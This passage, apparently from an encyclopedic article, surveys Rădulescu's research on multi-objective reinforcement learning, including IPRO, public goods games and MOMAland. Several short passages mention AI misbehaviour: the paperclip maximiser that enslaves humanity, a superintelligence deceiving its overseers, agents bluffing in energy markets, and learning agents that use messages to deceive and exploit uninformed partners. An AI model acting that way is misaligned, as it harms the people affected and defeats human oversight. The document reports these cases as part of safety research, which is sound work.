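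The paper's main example is a self-driving car, which has to limit travel time, energy use and harm to passengers, other people, animals and property. The engineers probably aren't ethicists or lawyers, and they may not be responsible for the car once it is on the road. Ethicists disagree among themselves, and priorities change. The paper therefore concludes that the reward is unlikely to be specified correctly on the first attempt.

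They propose a review-and-adjust cycle. The agent learns a coverage set, then selects the policy that fits its current utility function and carries it out. An overseer reviews the results after an incident or during a regular inspection. If the trade-off was poor, the overseer can switch to another policy without retraining. If the agent misjudged the consequences of its actions, it needs more training. If people discover an objective that nobody had included, they have to change the system itself.

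The cycle should also lead to better explanations, because an agent with separate objectives can report what it gave up and what another trade-off would have led to. An agent with a scalar reward can report little more than that its action had the highest expected reward.

*Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024), which Rădulescu again co-authored, extended this approach to problems with only one reward. It treats ordinary reinforcement learning as a special case in which the vector has one entry and the utility function leaves it unchanged. This reverses the DeepMind researchers' view of which problem is the general one. The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't show that agents built for vectors will learn better.

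The more useful idea in the 2024 paper is to keep the record of what happened separate from how the user values it. In one example, a mining company is considering a risky exploration project that might cause it to break its supply contracts. The company knows the contractual penalty but not how much a breach would damage its reputation. The agent could learn a policy for each of several estimates of that damage, and the managers could compare the policies before choosing one. The paper suggests doing the same with attitudes to risk and with the discount rate, which sets how much later rewards count.

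### Whether it is safe to maximise one number

Silver and colleagues present the pebble collector as a promising route to general intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues think it closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips. They criticise the DeepMind researchers for promoting artificial general intelligence without discussing safety or saying what reward would suit human interests.

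They also give a more ordinary example, in which software agents trade locally generated green energy for households. Each agent should keep its household comfortable and its bills low. They consider it unacceptable for an agent to bluff in its bids or manipulate the market, even though this might earn it more reward. Silver and colleagues had listed bluffing as a form of social intelligence that some environments require.

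The pebble collector is dangerous because of what its reward leaves out, and a vector reward can leave things out too. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles and for using little energy would still get no reward for protecting people. Once someone has chosen a utility function, the agent may also maximise it as relentlessly as it would a scalar reward. Separate objectives mainly help people notice and correct bad trade-offs.

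They can also help an agent recognise that it doesn't know which trade-off people want. In the paper's example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. The system identifies the parrot as an animal but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damaged products and lost production. It could ask a responsible person or shut down safely. If there is no time for either, it has to act and report what it did for later review. But this only works if animal safety is already one of its objectives.

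The 2024 paper suggests discouraging agents from collecting too much by using a utility function that is highest when the total reward equals a target and falls if the agent goes over it. A pebble collector with a target of 100 has no reason to pick up another once it has 100, though it might still go to extremes to make sure it has exactly that many. The paper acknowledges that a designer could build the same rule into a scalar reward, but keeping it in the utility function lets the agent learn policies for several targets at once.

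In their 2021 reply, Rădulescu and her eleven co-authors admit that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers or behave in ways too complex for humans to understand. They think oversight is still worth trying and that separate objectives would make a system more transparent, but they don't claim this guarantees control. The review cycle would therefore be least reliable with the kind of system in the paperclip example.

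### The costs of a non-linear utility function

With a non-linear utility function, ESR and SER may need different algorithms. Many learning methods rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a policy into the reward now and the value of what comes later. This split is impossible when the utility function takes a product or a minimum of the totals, so the agent has to remember what it has already collected. Vamplew and colleagues add that reward shaping, which gives extra rewards as hints to speed up learning, may change which policy is best.

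Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, which Rădulescu did not co-author, point out that an agent that relies on past rewards to choose its actions must still receive rewards after deployment. In their example, an agent first receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability and then chooses one of the same two rewards. Under ESR, its utility is the smaller of its two reward totals in each episode. If it remembers the first reward, it can choose the other and always end with (4, 4), for a utility of 4. Without that memory, it chooses wrongly half the time and averages 2.

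The agent therefore needs access to its rewards even after it has finished learning. This is easy in a video game or in online trading, but harder for a robot that learned to fold clothes in a laboratory, where thermal cameras and motion-capture sensors measured its rewards. A customer's home won't have that equipment.

Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards. In their example, though, the model would predict the average first reward, (2, 2), so the agent couldn't tell which reward it had actually received. If another route always gives (3, 3), an agent that can't see its actual rewards should take that route and get 3. They therefore recommend using the predicted rewards from the start of training whenever the real ones won't be available later.

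They present this need for memory as a difference between multi-objective and ordinary reinforcement learning, but much of it comes from the goal itself. A scalar reward equal to the smaller total, given at the end, would require the same memory.

### Several rewards in language models

Developers now often train language models with several rewards, and still commonly combine them into one number. GDPO, a 2026 technique, puts the rewards on a comparable scale before adding them. Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, object that the reward for a short answer can then offset the reward lost for a wrong one.

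They trained specialist models for qualities such as correct reasoning and conciseness, and a student model learned from them. For each answer the student gave to a maths problem, they checked the requirements in order of priority and assigned the specialist for the first one the answer failed. With four specialists, the student kept about 90% of their gains in accuracy and correct reasoning, compared with about 57% for the next best method. The alternatives included a single reward number that counted reasoning quality and conciseness only when the answer was right. The student also received detailed feedback from the specialists, which may explain part of its advantage, but assigning specialists at random worked less well.

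*A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems with a model that picks out and explains terms in online product descriptions. Late in training, some rewards kept rising at the expense of others. The researchers got steadier results by removing the parts of each update that conflicted with higher-priority objectives and limiting how far any one objective could dominate.

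### Her own statements on AI safety

No available source contains a statement by Rădulescu alone on AI risk or regulation. VUB lists her as a speaker on a panel called "Agents, Ethics, and the Future of Research" on 30 May 2023, but the listing doesn't record what she said. The 2021 reply's warnings about unsafe general intelligence are the joint view of its twelve authors. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) took up the argument without her in an AI Alignment Forum post, *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*.

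## Methods and experiments after the doctorate

Keeping objectives separate gives users more choice but usually gives the agent more to learn. In *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2022) explain when keeping them separate is worthwhile. The paper has 18 authors, and its first page lists Hayes and Rădulescu as equal contributors.

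### When to keep the objectives apart

An engineer who adjusts a single reward formula until the agent behaves acceptably has tried only a few formulas and can't know how much better another might have been. Hayes and colleagues add that researchers rarely report the computing time these adjustments take, so learning several policies from the start could use less of it overall.

One direct comparison comes from work on a wet clutch whose piston should engage quickly and smoothly. One study used a single reward and got acceptable results. A later study tried several utility functions, and some of the resulting policies were better than the original ones. This is encouraging, but it is one case, and more tuning of the single reward might have found the same policies.

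Whether the agent needs one policy or a coverage set depends mainly on what users know about their own preferences. Hayes and colleagues describe six situations, three of them taken from earlier work by Roijers and others:

| User's preferences | Example | What to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | A wind farm operator knows how to weigh power against wear | One policy |
| Learned during training | A traveller can't put a value on comfort but can rank sample journeys | One policy |
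| Unknown now, stated later | Nobody yet understands what wear on the turbines will cost | Coverage set |
| Never written down | A council chooses how to run a reservoir after seeing the options | Coverage set |
| Change over time | Successive governments buy military equipment | Coverage set |
| Open to revision | A city reviews how its traffic system performs | Coverage set |

In the traffic example, the city might find that pollution is high around a school. It could then split the pollution objective in two, one for the whole area and one for sensitive places, and retrain the agent.

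A coverage set is useful only if people can choose from it. People can look at every option in a small set. For larger sets, Hayes and colleagues suggest asking users to compare pairs of options and estimating each user's utility function from the answers. In their view, clearly displaying trade-offs between many objectives is an open problem.

The size of the set also depends on whether the agent may act at random. In the earlier delivery example, choosing diesel vans or cargo bikes with equal probability averages 5.5 on every objective, which beats the electric vans' 5. A firm that cares only about averages could therefore do without the electric vans. But patients would probably object to a doctor picking their medicine at random, and no town would accept a reservoir policy with a small chance of flooding it. When random choice is unacceptable, the options in the dents of the Pareto front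 matter again.

Users of the guide also state whether they judge each outcome separately (ESR) or the average (SER). Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, argue that some users need to do both. Their co-authors include Nowé, Roijers and Vamplew, but not Rădulescu. In their example, three workers share three tasks that expose them to a toxin. On the most toxic task, the most skilled worker takes in about 17.5 units a day, below the level of 25 around which immediate harm rises steeply. Over 30 days that adds up to 525, well above the monthly level of 400. The next most skilled worker could fill in on some days, but would take in 28 units each time. An employer who looks only at daily exposure or only at monthly exposure would miss one of these problems.

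### How IPRO finds the Pareto front

*Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2024) presents Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), a method for finding the Pareto front when policies must be deterministic. Rădulescu, who was co-supervising Röpke's doctorate, is the last of the paper's six authors.

The policies can use memory instead of randomness. Suppose an agent earns (3, 0) each time it collects a package and (0, 3) each time it delivers one, and each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Always collecting is worth (30, 0). An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between the two, which is worth about (15.8, 14.2).

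The outcomes (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) from the argument over scalar rewards illustrate how IPRO works. It first maximises each objective separately, which gives (10, 0) and (0, 10). It also minimises each objective, which gives 0 for both. Every possible result therefore lies in the square with opposite corners at (0, 0) and (10, 10).

IPRO then uses a single-objective solver to search for a policy that beats (0, 0) on both objectives. Only (4, 4) does. Any policy worse than (4, 4) on both objectives can be ignored, and none can be better on both, because the solver would have returned it. That leaves two rectangles to search. In one, the first score is below 4 and the second is above 4, and in the other it is the reverse. IPRO searches for a policy that beats (0, 4) and then for one that beats (4, 0). The solver finds neither, so the front is complete and the search ends.

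A solver can handle such a request in two ways. It can treat the two numbers as minimum requirements and maximise the sum of the rewards. Or it can calculate how far a policy exceeds each minimum, put these margins on a common scale and maximise the smallest one, with a small bonus for their total. The researchers used the second method in their experiments. If both minimums are 0, the smallest margin is 4 for (4, 4) and 0 for (10, 0), so the solver selects (4, 4), the compromise that a weighted sum would miss.

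The user can stop the search at any time and know how much might be missing. In this example, an undiscovered result could differ from the nearest known one by up to 10 points on some objective before the first request, and by up to 4 after it. Röpke and colleagues prove that this limit never rises and that IPRO brings it within any tolerance above zero in a finite number of rounds. If the range of each of d objectives is k times the tolerance, IPRO needs at most kᵈ − (k − 1)ᵈ rounds. For k = 10, that is 19 rounds with two objectives, 271 with three and 3,439 with four.

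### What it means to rely on single-objective solvers

These guarantees hold only if the solver finds a suitable policy whenever one exists. Finding such a policy is NP-hard for policies with memory and no randomness, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently. In the experiments, the solvers were neural networks trained with adapted versions of three standard algorithms (PPO, A2C and DQN), and such networks can miss policies. IPRO can correct an error if a later policy reveals it. Otherwise, the front will have a gap that the user doesn't know about.

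Röpke and colleagues ran each method five times on three test problems. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine weighs treasure against fuel, and the front has dents. In Minecart, a vehicle collects two kinds of ore while saving fuel. The front in Minecart has no dents, but chance affects the results. MO-Reacher has one objective for the distance to each of four balls. The table gives the largest distance from a missing policy to the nearest one found, averaged over the runs, so lower is better. The true fronts were unknown, so the researchers pooled the best policies from all the methods as a substitute.

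| Method | Deep Sea Treasure | Minecart | MO-Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| Pareto Conditioned Networks | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.5 |
| Envelope Q-Learning | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

GPI-LS and Envelope Q-Learning use weighted sums. They did best in Minecart, where weighted sums are enough, and worst in Deep Sea Treasure, where they aren't. Pareto Conditioned Networks, designed for deterministic problems, found the whole Pareto front in Deep Sea Treasure but did worst in MO-Reacher. IPRO with PPO or A2C did reasonably well everywhere, so it is a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know the shape of the front in advance.

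IPRO's results depended heavily on the solver, though. In MO-Reacher, its error was about five times as large with DQN as with A2C. IPRO should improve as single-objective learning improves, but the solver's weaknesses also carry over.

This reliance suggests that researchers can reuse much of ordinary reinforcement learning for problems with several objectives, instead of needing entirely new algorithms. It doesn't show that a single reward is enough, because the number being maximised changes from round to round and nobody has to decide on the final trade-off before seeing the options.

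IPRO's main drawback is that it generally needs more training experience than competing methods, because it learns one policy per round while they learn several at once. Reusing the same networks in every round saves some training, but in Minecart the results were still improving after ten million steps.

IPRO's policies also track the rewards they have received, so they would probably have the problem that Vamplew and Foale describe, where an agent still needs rewards after deployment. For users who care about averages, Vamplew and Foale recommend tracking the expected reward of each step instead, which a trained model could supply after deployment. IPRO would have to be adapted to do this.

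### Cooperation when agents don't know whether their interests align

Rădulescu studied cooperation among self-interested agents in three papers with Nicole Orzan, Erman Acar and Davide Grossi. Mannion co-wrote one of them. Orzan, of the University of Groningen, is first author on all three, and Rădulescu is last author.

All three use a public goods game. Each player has four coins and either keeps them or puts them in a shared pot. The game multiplies the pot by a factor f and divides it equally among all players, including those who kept their coins. With two players and f = 1.5, each gets 6 if both contribute and 4 if neither does. If only one contributes, that player gets 3 and the other gets 7. Each player therefore does better by keeping the coins, whatever the other does. If f is below 1, contributing wastes coins, and if it is above 2, contributing is best for both.

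The agents learned to play games with many values of f, but they often saw the value with random noise added. The noise had a standard deviation of 2, so an agent that saw 3.5 could easily be in a game where contributing was a mistake.

In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) drew pairs from a pool of ten agents and measured how often they contributed. They also tested two remedies. One was a reputation system, in which agents earned a good reputation by cooperating with reputable partners and refusing to cooperate with disreputable ones. The other was an internal reward based on how well an agent would do against a copy of itself.

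| Share of contributions | f = 0.5 | f = 1.5 | f = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f known | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| f uncertain | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Uncertain, with reputation | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Uncertain, with internal reward | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| Uncertain, with both | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.83 |

Uncertainty clearly did harm at f = 3.5, where everyone should contribute. The drop at f = 1.5 is harder to interpret because the 0.78 is itself unexpected. Selfish agents should have kept their coins, as agents using a simpler learning method did. The researchers suggest that habits from the more cooperative games may have carried over. Both remedies restored some cooperation, but they also led agents to contribute more at f = 0.5, where contributing only wastes coins.

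The researchers also added agents programmed to follow the reputation rule. When these made up 90% of the pool, contributions reached 0.98 at f = 1.5 and 1.00 at f = 3.5. Much of that may be the programmed agents' own behaviour, since the averages seem to include them.

In *Learning in public goods games*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2025) let agents send each other free, non-binding messages. When agents knew that f was 1.5, those without messages ended up keeping their coins, while those with messages contributed with a probability of 0.32. This effect appeared with only one of the two learning algorithms they tried. When all agents were uncertain about f, communication could increase cooperation. When only some were uncertain, the informed agents learned to use messages to deceive and exploit them. The training encouraged agents to send varied messages and react to them, so the results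 don't show that agents would communicate without that encouragement.

The study of attitudes to risk is the only one of the three with vector rewards. In *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) counted what a player gets from the pot and what the player keeps as two separate rewards. An agent's utility was the amount from the pot raised to the power β, plus the amount kept. The researchers treated agents with β above 1 as risk-seeking and those with β below 1 as risk-averse. They trained 20 agents, which played in groups of four. In every game, agents moved towards keeping their coins when β was 0.5 and contributed much more when β was 2 or higher.

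However, β changes how much agents value the pot as well as their attitude to risk. If two players both contribute at f = 3, each is certain to get 12 coins from the pot. With β = 0.5, those 12 coins are worth only about 3.5, less than the four coins the player could have kept. Such an agent would prefer that nobody contribute, even with no risk. With β = 2, contributing alone at f = 1.5 is worth 9, compared with 4 for keeping the coins when nobody contributes, so the dilemma disappears. The results therefore partly reflect how much agents valued the pot.

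In this study, uncertainty increased cooperation in the dilemmas, but in the reputation study it reduced cooperation. Agents that can't tell games apart probably behave more alike across them, so cooperation rises where it was low and falls where it was high.

More recent experiments also suggest that cooperation can be fragile. *Avalon-M1* (2026) tested a model trained on collective rewards in a public goods game. Without punishment for free riders, contributions peaked at 81% during training, fell to 31% and recovered only to 50–53%. With punishment, they stayed close to the maximum.

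### MOMAland and the problems nobody can yet solve

Researchers in this field have often built their own test problems, which makes results hard to compare because small differences between simulations can change how well an algorithm performs. *MOMALAND* (Felten, Ucak and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public collection of more than ten problems with a common programming interface. Rădulescu is the last of the paper's 13 authors. In one problem, agents surround a target and try to stay close to it but far from one another. The learned Pareto front shows the trade-off between these goals, with tighter formations bringing a higher risk of collision.

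MOMAland also includes learning algorithms for comparison and tools for using existing methods. The tools can put one controller in charge of all the agents or combine the objectives into one number. Felten and colleagues describe both as common simplifications of real problems, so these methods are only a starting point.

Researchers don't yet agree on what counts as a solution to some of the problems. This is especially difficult when each agent has its own rewards and nobody knows the utility functions. One candidate is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, which follows Shapley and Rigby's idea that each player's result should be on the Pareto front given what the others do. Felten and colleagues know of few methods that can find all such equilibria, and the one they give as an example works only in games with special structure, such as symmetric ones.

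Their formal definition doesn't quite match this idea, because it compares whole combinations of policies without holding the other players' policies fixed. In the ordinary public goods game at f = 1.5, both players contributing would satisfy the definition, although either would gain by stopping. Both players keeping their coins would not satisfy it, although this is the game's only equilibrium.

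Other researchers now cite this work. For example, the acoustics paper *Reinforcement learning to design near-perfect acoustic absorbers* (2026) cites the practical guide. The Vrije Universiteit Brussel lists two other works that Rădulescu co-wrote in 2025, one on detecting poisoning attacks in swarms and one on combining reinforcement learning with planning. It lists no papers by her from 2026, though work done at Utrecht might not appear there.

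In *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xia and Herrmann (2026) cite MOMAland, the practical guide and Rădulescu's earlier survey. They argue that separate objectives can help agents cooperate. Their method estimates how much each agent contributed to each objective and lets the agents learn different priorities while serving one team goal. In a simulation of moving particles, it found better Pareto fronts than the comparison methods. But all the agents shared one reward vector and the team's utility was a weighted sum, so the method does not address the hardest problems in MOMAland.
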